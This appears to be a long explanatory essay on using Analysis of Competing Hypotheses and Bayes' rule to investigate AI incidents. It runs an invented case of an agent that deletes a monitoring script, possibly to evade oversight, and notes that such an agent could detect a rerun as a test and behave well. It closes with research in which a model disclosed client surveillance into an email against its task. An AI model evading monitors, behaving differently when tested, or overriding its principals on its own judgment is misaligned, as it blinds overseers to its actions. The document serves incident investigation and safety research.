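**Step 6** is to ask how much the conclusion depends on a few items. In this case it depends on one, the omission from the summary. If the company's software limits summaries to five lines, that limit could explain the omission, and without that row all three hypotheses tie. Heuer also advised analysts to consider at this step whether someone could have manipulated the key evidence. The agent wrote both the summary and the reasoning, so the matrix contains nothing from an independent source.

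**Step 7** is to report the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and explain why the analysts rejected the ones they did. Heuer pointed out that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance, so a decision based on that phrase could have as much as a 45% chance of relying on a false hypothesis.

Finally, in **step 8**, the analysts name future events that would change their minds. They might write down that they will take evasion more seriously if the agent disables another monitor that doesn't slow anything down. Committing to this in advance makes it harder to explain the event away later.

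### Why only the minuses count

Heuer ignores the pluses because an analyst can find many facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis. Evidence that clearly conflicts with a hypothesis is harder to find and more useful. This is good advice for an engineer who already believes that six lines in a log prove sabotage.

Counting only the negative ratings can produce odd results, though. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence, where hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. A fits four of the items very well and conflicts strongly with the fifth. B is neutral on three items, fits one weakly and conflicts weakly with another. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher.

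Whether that is wrong depends on what probability a −2 stands for. Suppose the ratings from +2 down to −2 stand for a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The chance of seeing all five items is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066, under A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.026, under B. The evidence favors A by 2.5 to 1. But if −2 means a 1% chance, A's figure falls to 0.0066 and the evidence favors B by 4 to 1. Heuer's rule therefore works best when the contrary evidence is close to impossible under the hypothesis, such as proof from a log that the agent was switched off at the time.

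Evidence about motives is rarely that strong. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that observations can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan disproves "all swans are white". But "this agent deleted this script by mistake" is a claim about a single event, and a suspicious omission only makes it less likely.

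### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It needs a starting probability for each hypothesis, also called a prior, and a likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Multiply the two for each hypothesis, then divide each result by the total:

P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence given hypothesis) ÷ the sum of that product over all the hypotheses

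Suppose the company's experience suggests starting probabilities of 0.60 for mistake, 0.38 for recklessness and 0.02 for deliberate evasion. The team estimates that a mistaken agent would leave the deletion out of its summary with probability 0.3, a reckless one with probability 0.5 and one trying to escape monitoring with probability 0.9. For the complaint about slow builds, the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. The complaint is weak evidence because an agent working on a slow build may well complain about it whatever its reason for deleting the script.

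| Hypothesis | Start | After the omission | After the complaint | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.180 | 0.180 × 0.5 = 0.0900 | 43% |
| Recklessness | 0.38 | 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.190 | 0.190 × 0.6 = 0.1140 | 54% |
| Deliberate evasion | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.018 × 0.3 = 0.0054 | 2.6% |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.388 | 0.2094 | 100% |

The last column is each product divided by 0.2094. ACH ranked recklessness and evasion equal, but here recklessness is about 21 times as likely. Mistake, which came last under ACH, is a close second.

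The difference comes from the starting probabilities. Evasion was rare to begin with, and ACH has no separate place for that fact. If all three hypotheses had started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would have put recklessness at 42% and evasion at 38%, nearly a tie. The rule about minuses doesn't explain the difference, because adding in the positive ratings gives recklessness and evasion +2 each, so they still tie. Dhami and colleagues point out more generally that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when the starting probabilities are far from equal.

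The starting probabilities are also the weakest part of the calculation, because there are no good base rates for motives. If the team gives evasion a starting probability of 10% and reduces the other two in proportion, the final probability of evasion is 13% instead of 2.6%. The team should report both figures so that the head of safety can see how much the result depends on the starting guess.

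### What one rerun adds

The team now restores the files as they were before the deletion and makes one change, so that the script no longer slows the build. It then reruns the agent enough times to tell whether the deletions stop.

If the agent was reckless and only wanted a faster build, it no longer has a reason to delete the script, so the team gives a 0.9 chance that the deletions stop. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it still has a reason to delete the script, so the team gives a 0.1 chance. A mistaken agent is harder to predict. It might never look at the script if the build runs well, or it might still delete it, thinking it is junk, so the team settles on 0.6. The chances that the deletions persist are therefore 0.1 for recklessness, 0.9 for evasion and 0.4 for mistake.

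| Hypothesis | Product so far | If deletion stops | Probability | If deletion persists | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 0.0900 | × 0.6 = 0.05400 | 34% | × 0.4 = 0.03600 | 69% |
| Recklessness | 0.1140 | × 0.9 = 0.10260 | 65% | × 0.1 = 0.01140 | 22% |
| Deliberate evasion | 0.0054 | × 0.1 = 0.00054 | 0.3% | × 0.9 = 0.00486 | 9% |
| Total | 0.2094 | 0.15714 | 100% | 0.05226 | 100% |

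If the deletions stop, recklessness is clearly the most likely explanation, and the probability of evasion falls close to zero. If they persist, mistake becomes the most likely explanation, because an agent that keeps deleting a harmless file usually does so because it thinks the file is junk. The probability of evasion still more than triples, to 9%, which might be enough to justify containing the agent while the team investigates further. If the starting probability of evasion had been 10%, it would now be 36%.

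The rerun is more useful than another reading of the log because its expected result differs so much between the hypotheses. The omission is 1.8 times as likely under evasion as under recklessness (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and the complaint is half as likely (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Together they multiply the odds of evasion against recklessness by 0.9, which barely helps the team distinguish between the two. The rerun multiplies those odds by nine if the deletions persist and divides them by nine if they stop.

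Rereading the log would also mostly turn up evidence similar to what the team already has. Suppose an engineer finds a second complaint about slow builds and enters it as new evidence with the same likelihoods. Recklessness rises from 54% to 59% and evasion falls from 2.6% to 1.4%, although an agent that complains once is likely to complain again whatever its motive. The rerun produces new behavior, and the team can write down its likelihoods before seeing the result, which it can't do with a log it has already read. These advantages don't help if the agent recognizes the rerun as a test and behaves well for that reason. The team would then have to change the likelihoods, particularly the 0.1 for evasion.

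### Where the logic is weak

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) illustrates the neglect of base rates with an example from two earlier critics. An analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and concludes that the country is probably enriching uranium, because enrichment would explain the gas. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so an oil-rich country may well have the gas without a nuclear program. The analyst failed to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Someone who finds an incomplete summary and thinks "that's what a deceptive agent would write" makes the same error if honest agents often write incomplete summaries.

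Another weakness is that ACH never defines "consistent". Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that one analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third just a feeling that the two go together. The two probabilities can be very different. In the invented case, an evasive agent has a 90% chance of omitting the deletion, but an agent that omits the deletion has less than a 5% chance of being evasive (0.018 ÷ 0.388).

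Even an analyst who has one meaning in mind can apply it unevenly, as in the matrix above. The omission under mistake and the complaint under evasion each had a 30% chance, but the omission got −1 and the complaint got 0. An analyst could defend the 0 by arguing that an agent planning to escape monitoring might still dislike slow builds. But if both cells had received −1, evasion would have had a mark against it and recklessness would have won outright instead of tying.

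The second complaint about slow builds would also be a problem in the matrix, because ACH includes no guidance on evidence that isn't independent. In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate. Bayes' rule alone doesn't solve this. Multiplying the likelihoods of the omission and the complaint was valid only if the two are unrelated for any given motive, which may be false if an agent under pressure to finish quickly both complains more and writes shorter summaries.

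ACH and Bayes' rule both assume that exactly one hypothesis on the list is true, but a model can be both confused and reckless. For example, the agent might have misunderstood what the script did and also ignored a comment asking it to check with a person before deleting anything. The team can sort such cases by first asking whether the agent recognized that its developers wanted the script kept. If it didn't, the team can then ask whether it had seen signs of possible harm.

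Those questions reveal a gap in the list that is easy to miss because the percentages add up to 100. An agent might have known that its developers wanted the script and deleted it just to speed up the build, with no wish to escape monitoring. None of the three hypotheses covers a knowing violation without deliberate evasion. The rerun wouldn't distinguish such a violation from recklessness, because in both cases the rerun removes the agent's reason to delete the script. If the deletions stop, some of the 65% assigned to recklessness may belong to this fourth hypothesis.

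### What defenders reply

In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, Niemoczynski (2025) complains more broadly that ACH treats the hypothesis that survives testing as the most likely to be true, whereas in Popper's account a surviving theory has only avoided refutation so far. A hypothesis might have little evidence against it because nobody looked, or because someone hid the evidence. In Niemoczynski's example, analysts who see no radiation may reject the idea that India conducted a nuclear test, even though India could be concealing one.

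Heuer (2007), in *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, uses India's nuclear testing to argue for ACH. In Heuer's account, India did little to hide its preparations for a test in 1995 and 1996, and American pressure stopped it. Two years later, American agencies reported no sign that a test was coming, and India carried one out. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts consider a concealed test and ask whether they could expect to see evidence of it. This answers much of Niemoczynski's complaint, at least for analysts who follow Heuer's text closely. But Heuer made this claim in hindsight, and no procedure can guarantee that someone will suggest the right hypothesis.

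Niemoczynski would replace ACH with a table in which analysts rate how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, from 1 to 5, and choose the hypothesis with the highest total. In a made-up Indian case, concealed testing gets 20 points, natural earthquakes 15 and no testing 11, whereas ACH ranks natural earthquakes first. But "natural earthquakes" and "no testing" can both be true, so they overlap, as mistake and recklessness do. The totals also ignore base rates, which is a serious drawback for AI incidents because assuming a sufficiently clever and secretive agent can explain almost anything in a log. If the five ACH ratings for the deleted script are converted to scores from 1 to 5, recklessness and evasion tie again, at 8 points each.

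Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the count of minuses a rough ranking and tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Analysts who disagree with the result have probably left out something that influenced them and should add it. A team could therefore add a row for the fact that agents rarely try to escape monitoring and rate it −2 for evasion, which would break the tie in favor of recklessness. This fix is crude, because recklessness started out 19 times as likely as evasion and the scale stops at −2, but it does bring the base rate into the analysis.

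ACH ranks hypotheses but doesn't measure how likely they are, so a score of −2 doesn't mean twice as unlikely as −1. But the ranking can still be poor, as when a hypothesis with a 54% chance ties with one that has a 2.6% chance. Dhami and colleagues attribute some of the ties their analysts produced to the coarse five-point scale.

The best argument for ACH may be the record it leaves. Heuer reported in 2007 that many CIA users liked it most as a way of understanding their disagreements with colleagues, and that referring to the matrix made those arguments less personal. If the safety team rates the omission +2 for evasion and the engineers who built the agent rate it 0, both sides can see what they disagree about. They could then check the company's logs to see how often the agent leaves minor deletions out of its summaries. A regulator who reads the report months later can also follow the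 reasoning.

Heuer also wanted a method that analysts with no training or interest in statistics would use. He conceded that settling on the first plausible answer saves time and usually works, but said it gives no protection against surprise. ACH requires analysts to fill in every column, so they have to spend time on explanations they had thought unlikely. For example, an engineer who is sure the agent made a mistake has to think about what evasion would look like.

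### Putting probabilities in the matrix

Analysts can keep the matrix and still avoid several of these problems. Heuer's chapter says they can replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires. Many descriptions of ACH leave this option out. According to Dhami and colleagues, analysts who follow the British defence ministry's handbook also judge how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, but they turn their answers into scores from 0 to 4 and add them up. The totals include supporting evidence, which ACH ignores, but still leave out the hypotheses' starting probabilities.

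*Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) turns the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how some factors affect the probability of others. Each hypothesis gets a starting probability, and each arrow gets a set of likelihoods. The analyst can add a node between the hypotheses and the evidence, such as "the agent was under time pressure", to represent the link between short summaries and complaints about speed. Software can then test how much the answer depends on each piece of evidence and recommend what to collect next. In the invented case, it should recommend the rerun over a search for more complaints. Automatic conversion from an ACH table gives every arrow the same placeholder probability, so analysts have to replace these with real estimates.

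Pope and Jøsang keep Heuer's first two and last two steps and replace the middle four. Their version requires a set of hypotheses of which exactly one must be true. Analysts supply base rates and judge how likely a clue is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false. The software uses these answers to calculate how diagnostic each clue is, so analysts don't have to estimate that directly. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a structured technique for building Bayesian networks in groups, which would let the safety team and the agent's engineers argue over the same diagram.

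All these methods take more work than ACH. The small deleted-script case needed three starting probabilities and six likelihoods before the rerun, and a real incident with fifteen items of evidence and five hypotheses would need 75 likelihoods. Most companies couldn't produce that many good estimates in an afternoon, but they could write down starting probabilities for the main explanations and likelihoods for the two or three most diagnostic items. That would have been enough to distinguish recklessness from evasion in the deleted-script case.

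## Does the analysis of competing hypotheses improve judgment?

A method with flawed logic can still be worth using if it helps people reach better conclusions. Researchers have run only a handful of experiments on ACH, and most found no overall improvement in judgment. People who used ACH did get better at recognizing which evidence was useful, a skill that matters a good deal in an AI investigation.

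### A prisoner from one of four tribes

The most detailed test involved 50 analysts from a British intelligence organization, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Mandel and colleagues randomly chose half of them to take a course in ACH and then use it on a problem. The other half could approach the problem however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

The analysts read about a man captured in Zuma, a fictional region with four tribes, and had to judge how likely he was to belong to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 clues about the man, and the percentage of each tribe that fit each clue. For example, the man was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo tribes but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. In the story he had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume he wasn't lying.

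The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the clues as independent of one another within each tribe. The table compares these probabilities with two other calculations from the same figures. One uses the clues but ignores the sizes of the tribes. The other is the ACH inconsistency score an analyst would get by rating a clue −2 if it was true of 10% of a tribe's members, −1 if it was true of 25%, and 0 or higher if it was true of 40% or more.

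| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the clues alone | Correct probability | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | −7 |

Acanda fits the clues best, but only one Zuman in 20 belongs to it, so the man is most likely a Conda. An analyst who scored the clues this way and followed ACH exactly would get a four-way tie. A stricter analyst might rate a 40% chance as −1, which would lower Dengo to −9 and leave the other three tied.

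Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. The error was 0.26 for analysts who used ACH and 0.21 for those who didn't. Random numbers would have given an error of 0.33. Both groups did worse than they would have by ignoring the evidence and writing 25% for every tribe, which would have given an error of 0.135.

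The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the error by 0.02 to increasing it by 0.11. Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make intelligence assessments worse, and they calculate a 62% chance that a randomly picked analyst from the ACH group would do worse than one from the other group. A safer conclusion is that ACH didn't help on this problem and may have hurt. According to a further analysis, the answers in both groups contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

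The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 1. On average they added up to 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people who judge several possibilities one at a time tend to assign each too high a probability. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their totals were 0.95 and 0.98. A safety team that separately estimates the probabilities of a mistake, recklessness and a knowing violation should expect them to add up to more than 100%.

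ACH is meant only to rank hypotheses, so Mandel and colleagues compared each analyst's ranking with the correct one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The average was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, which is no real difference.

ACH did make analysts much better at rating how useful each clue was. On average, their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how much each clue actually improved the odds of picking the right tribe, compared with 0.17 in the group without ACH. But the ACH users who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly. In the group without ACH, analysts with better ratings did make smaller errors.

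Mandel and colleagues hadn't predicted this result and want someone to repeat the experiment. They suggest that analysts learn how useful each clue is by working across the rows of the matrix, but lose much of this knowledge when they add up the minuses.

### What the trained analysts did

In a 2019 paper, Dhami and colleagues studied the written work of the analysts who judged the prisoner. A footnote makes clear that the 50 people are the same, so the two papers count as one trial of ACH.

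The ACH course lasted half a day, and most analysts who took it departed from the method. ACH requires analysts to count only the evidence against each tribe. Five of the 25 did this, 19 also counted the supporting evidence, and one counted only the supporting evidence. Some totals for the untrained group in the table are below 25 because not everyone left enough written work to check.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
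|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how much the answer depended on a few items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Tied two or more tribes | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
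| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The first three rows show that the training worked in some respects. Trained analysts were more thorough, and far more of them asked whether their answer depended on a few items of evidence. But they were much less likely to use the sizes of the tribes, which determined the right answer in this problem. ACH has no step for base rates such as these, and the course may have drawn attention away from them.

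The experiment tested a short course, not ACH itself, and analysts with more practice might do better. Following the method more strictly wouldn't necessarily have helped here, though, since an analyst who did so could easily have ended up with a tie. It may also be hard to get analysts to follow the method strictly. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. A company that teaches its engineers ACH in an afternoon should expect them to take similar shortcuts.

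The trained analysts were also erratic in their scoring. Only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule the same way to every clue, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring Dhami and colleagues could check. Small differences in scoring can reverse an ACH ranking even when analysts agree about the evidence. In an example adapted from Mandel and colleagues, five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more heavily against hypothesis B. An analyst who rates the three heavier items −2 gets −5 for A and −6 for B, so A ranks first. A colleague who reserves −2 for near-impossibilities rates all eight items −1 and gets −5 for A and −3 for B, so B ranks first.

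Without any instruction, 14 of the 25 untrained analysts drew the same kind of table that ACH recommends. The experiment therefore compared ACH with ordinary careful reasoning, which already had some of ACH's features. It provides less evidence about how ACH compares with a snap judgment, the kind someone might make after seeing an alarming screenshot.

### Correcting the numbers afterward

Mandel and colleagues also tested two ways to improve the analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. The first is coherentization, which changes a set of probabilities as little as possible to make them obey the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes {.2, .3, .4, .3}, which adds up to 1.2. The closest set that adds up to 1 is {.15, .25, .35, .25}, because taking 0.05 from each removes the extra 0.2. "Closest" means the shortest straight-line distance between the old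 numbers and the new ones:

distance = √[(.2 − .15)² + (.3 − .25)² + (.4 − .35)² + (.3 − .25)²] = 0.10

The distance also measures how incoherent the original answers were. An analyst whose probabilities already add up to 1 has a distance of zero.

Coherentization reduced the average error of all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15 (35%). It helped the ACH group more because their probabilities added up to totals further from 1, and afterward the two groups were almost equally accurate. Any harm ACH did in this experiment therefore came mostly from inflated totals. Simply dividing each probability by the analyst's total would have worked slightly better, reducing the error to 0.13.

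Division is probably also the better choice for AI incidents, where the most serious explanation is often the least likely. Suppose an engineer gives mistake 70%, recklessness 60% and deliberate evasion 5%, for a total of 135%. Coherentization would rule out evasion by changing these to 55%, 45% and 0%, the nearest set of numbers that totals 100%. Dividing each estimate by the total instead gives about 52%, 44% and 4%.

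The second correction is averaging. When Mandel and colleagues coherentized the probabilities of all 50 analysts and then averaged them, the error fell to 0.09, 61% below where it started. Averaging just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts didn't help.

Averaging the analysts' answers reduced error, but averaging random answers reduced it by about as much. With enough sets of random answers that each add up to 100%, the average for each tribe will be about 25%. That gives an error of about 0.135, almost 60% below the 0.33 for a single random set. Much of the improvement therefore came from canceling out extreme answers, not from the wisdom of crowds. The analysts did know something about the tribes, because averaging more of their answers brought the ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, while averaging random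 answers did not improve the ranking.

A safety team can use both corrections with very little effort. Two or three people would separately write down their probabilities, and each person's would be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. The team would then average the results across people. This should limit the damage from one person's wild guess, though it won't produce knowledge that nobody on the team has.

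### Does it reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, so a fair test should measure bias as well as accuracy. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) at MITRE, an American research organization, gave 24 volunteers a real case, the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The case had three possible explanations, two accidental and one deliberate. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device to kill himself and others.

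The volunteers read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations to show how confident they were in each. They also rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted every explanation. The ACH group entered these ratings in a matrix as they read, and the others gave theirs at the end.

Cheikes and colleagues then checked whether people's confidence in an explanation predicted how they rated the next round of evidence. It shouldn't, because how well evidence fits an explanation doesn't depend on how much anyone already believed it. But people gave more weight to evidence for the explanations they already favored, though they rarely read a clear contradiction as support. The correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, not a significant difference.

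ACH seemed to work much better for novices than for experienced analysts. Among volunteers who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure of 0.77 comes from only five people, and the statistical test overstated the strength of the novice result by treating the novices' nine sets of ratings as 45 separate observations. If the result holds, it might encourage AI companies, since few safety engineers have worked in intelligence.

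Volunteers sometimes treated evidence as meaningful when the researchers considered it irrelevant to an explanation. ACH made these errors more balanced but not less common. In the last three rounds, volunteers without ACH made 78 such errors, 61 in favor of the explanation and 17 against it. ACH users made 101, 53 in favor and 48 against. Nobody has settled what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't show which group came closer to the truth.

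Later experiments have been less encouraging. In 2019, Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. Whitesmith also points out that many well-known studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and that this doesn't necessarily make them too weak to detect an effect. That is reasonable when the effect is large, but a comparison that depends on five people is still unreliable.

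ACH can't remove confirmation bias from people who don't have it. In *Test of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), 191 law students considered a criminal case. They preferred to ask questions that might clear the suspect, whether or not they used ACH. They also gave more weight to evidence of innocence than to evidence of guilt. Only about a third of those trained in ACH said they had used its matrix.

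Professional analysts may also be less biased than Heuer feared. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on problems designed to reveal how they weighed evidence, about 66% considered the evidence both for and against each hypothesis. Another 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. The layout of the matrix may matter too. In a test with 161 students and staff at a British university, people who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's layout, were the least likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. This layout is easy to try, but nobody has shown that it improves real investigations.

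### When the evidence is vague

Real investigators rarely get exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and gave them six graffiti cases, in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that made one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants' reports graded using the Admiralty Code.

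Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability each phrase and grade meant to them. The researchers could then calculate what followed from each person's own numbers. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects an A1 report to be right 95% of the time and an F3 report 55% of the time. The background check says the suspect is likely a street artist, an F3 informant agrees, and an A1 informant says he is a gang member.

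The odds that he is a street artist start at 3 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.2, for the F3 report raises them to roughly 3.7 to 1. Dividing by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, for the A1 report lowers them to about 0.19 to 1, which is a 16% chance.

The participants' final answers differed from what their own numbers implied by an average of 31 percentage points, and favored the same hypothesis as those numbers only 65% of the time. ACH made no significant difference to either figure. Both groups were too cautious. Their own numbers implied answers an average of 33 points away from fifty-fifty, but their actual answers, once adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away.

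The six cases formed three pairs of mirror images, with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped, so a consistent person would swap the probabilities too. ACH users deviated from this by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This counts against the common belief that a fixed procedure makes people more consistent.

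ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. When they thought an informant was no more accurate than a coin flip, the report should have had no effect on their ratings in the matrix, but they still moved the ratings toward the informant's claim, by about a third as much as for a report they considered certain to be true. An AI team could easily make the same error with an anonymous screenshot that supposedly shows sabotage. If someone adds the screenshot to the matrix and enters +1 under sabotage because that is what it depicts, it influences the result even though nobody can judge its source.

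This experiment also has limits. The participants weren't analysts, they learned ACH from a single slide followed by instructions at each step, and the cases had no correct answers, so the researchers could measure only consistency. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. The participants' answers were less coherent afterward, and the group averages were less accurate.

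Mandel took part in all three of these experiments and has criticized ACH for years, but the MITRE team and Whitesmith, who worked separately, didn't find a general benefit either. A large trial by researchers with no history in the dispute would still be valuable.

### The case in favor

Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 core structured techniques was much more positive, concluding that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this verdict, arguing that the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and hardly ever measured accuracy. Dhami and colleagues describe one study in which nine groups of three students all used ACH, with no comparison group, and another that compared ACH with two techniques not designed for testing hypotheses. Coulthart also wrote before most of the larger experiments, and the same verdict would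 be hard to defend today.

The most favorable experimental result for ACH's accuracy comes from one of the oldest studies, published in 2000 by the Joint Military Intelligence College. Analysts at American military commands solved two problems. Artner and colleagues report that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy on one and had little effect on the other. Cheikes and colleagues note that both problems had fewer than 20 pieces of evidence. This suggests that ACH can help with some problems, but one success out of two isn't enough to show which ones.

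In a 2016 assessment for RAND, Artner and colleagues examined finished intelligence as well as experiments. They read 63 reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole American intelligence community. Structured techniques appeared in 18 of them, sometimes only in a box or an appendix. Artner and colleagues judged that these 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, and were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at logical argument.

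That is encouraging for structured techniques in general but provides almost no evidence about ACH. None of the 18 reports visibly used it, though some analysts may have done so without mentioning it. Most used alternative scenarios, and the rest relied on methods such as lists of warning signs or a check of key assumptions. All 18 were also mainly about what might happen, whereas an AI investigation is usually about something that has already happened. Artner and colleagues thought diagnostic techniques could make the reasoning in such cases easier to follow, but they had no examples to examine. They also didn't check whether any of the reports were right.

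Artner and colleagues also report sensible reasons for using the techniques, such as making the reasoning visible to readers and helping people with different backgrounds work together. Some regional offices reportedly used them with good results on hard questions for senior officials. Agencies have also spent a great deal on them, which Artner and colleagues take as a sign that the agencies' experience has been positive. But Congress had required alternative analysis since 2004, so agencies had a reason to spend the money whether or not the techniques worked.

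The argument from transparency is the strongest of these, but it is weaker than it looks because nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Heuer allowed analysts to overrule the matrix, but if a safety team does so without recording why, a regulator who reads the matrix may misunderstand why the company cleared its model. A simple remedy is to require a sentence of explanation whenever the conclusion differs from the matrix.

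### What carries over to AI incidents

None of these experiments involved an AI system, and the laboratory problems left out much of what makes an AI incident hard to analyze. The four-tribes problem gave participants every hypothesis and the exact statistics for every clue. A team investigating a deleted script has to think of the explanations itself, without knowing what percentage of reckless agents leave a deletion out of their summaries.

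The missing hypotheses matter most, because ACH might do more good by making people list alternatives than by helping them score the list. Nearly all the British analysts identified all four tribes, with or without training, because the instructions named them. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether ACH helps a team think of an explanation it would otherwise have missed, such as a knowing violation by an agent that doesn't want to escape monitoring. Dhami and colleagues describe one small project, with 27 junior engineers, that did count the hypotheses people came up with. Those using ACH didn't consistently do better than those using other techniques.

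Mandel and colleagues answer that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a murky one. This is plausible for the scoring, because vague evidence gives people more room to rate it inconsistently, as the graffiti cases showed. It is less convincing for the list of hypotheses, because everyone who worked on the easy problem was given that list. Until someone tests that part of ACH properly, a company can reasonably make its investigators write down several explanations and still distrust the scores.

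AI investigators can also benefit more than the British analysts did from knowing which clues are useful, the one thing that ACH clearly improved. The analysts had a fixed set of clues, so this knowledge helped only if they could combine the clues well. An AI team can often produce new evidence by rerunning the model, and a matrix could help it decide which reruns to do. The team could then set the matrix aside and estimate the probabilities directly.

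People may also need training for that last step. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which analysts worked through eight problems, each time judging the probabilities of two hypotheses and then choosing between them. Only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had judged more probable. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning, which used diagrams to break a population into groups, 83% did. The lesson required no software, and a company could teach it to the few people who decide whether to halt a model.

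An AI company could also run a better trial of ACH than an intelligence agency can. It could train some models to evade monitoring and others to make careless mistakes, collect transcripts in which both kinds of model delete the same script, and give the transcripts to investigators without telling them which kind of model produced each one. Half of the investigators would use ACH and half would work as they pleased. The company would know the right answer in every case, so it could count each group's missed dangerous models and false alarms.

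## How can rival explanations be tested on the model itself?

Unlike intelligence analysts, AI investigators can often test an explanation by rerunning the model under changed conditions. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the essay, follows a two-step protocol.

Investigators first read the chain of thought to collect hypotheses about why the model acted. They then test what each hypothesis predicts by editing the prompt or the environment, meaning the files, tools and messages the model encounters. The researchers practiced on six artificial environments in which models do something worrying. Nobody knows the models' true reasons, so the researchers look for agreement among several independent experiments.

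### Why reading the reasoning isn't enough

The reasons a model writes down are useful leads, but they can mislead about which reason matters most. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email seeking money from investors. The files included a legal review showing that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with mundane material.

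Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single edit, though ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. The model also disclosed the problem more often in emails to the company's board (88%) than in those to a regulator (23%) or landlords (11%). If ethics were the only motive, the model would presumably have told the regulator at least as often as the board.

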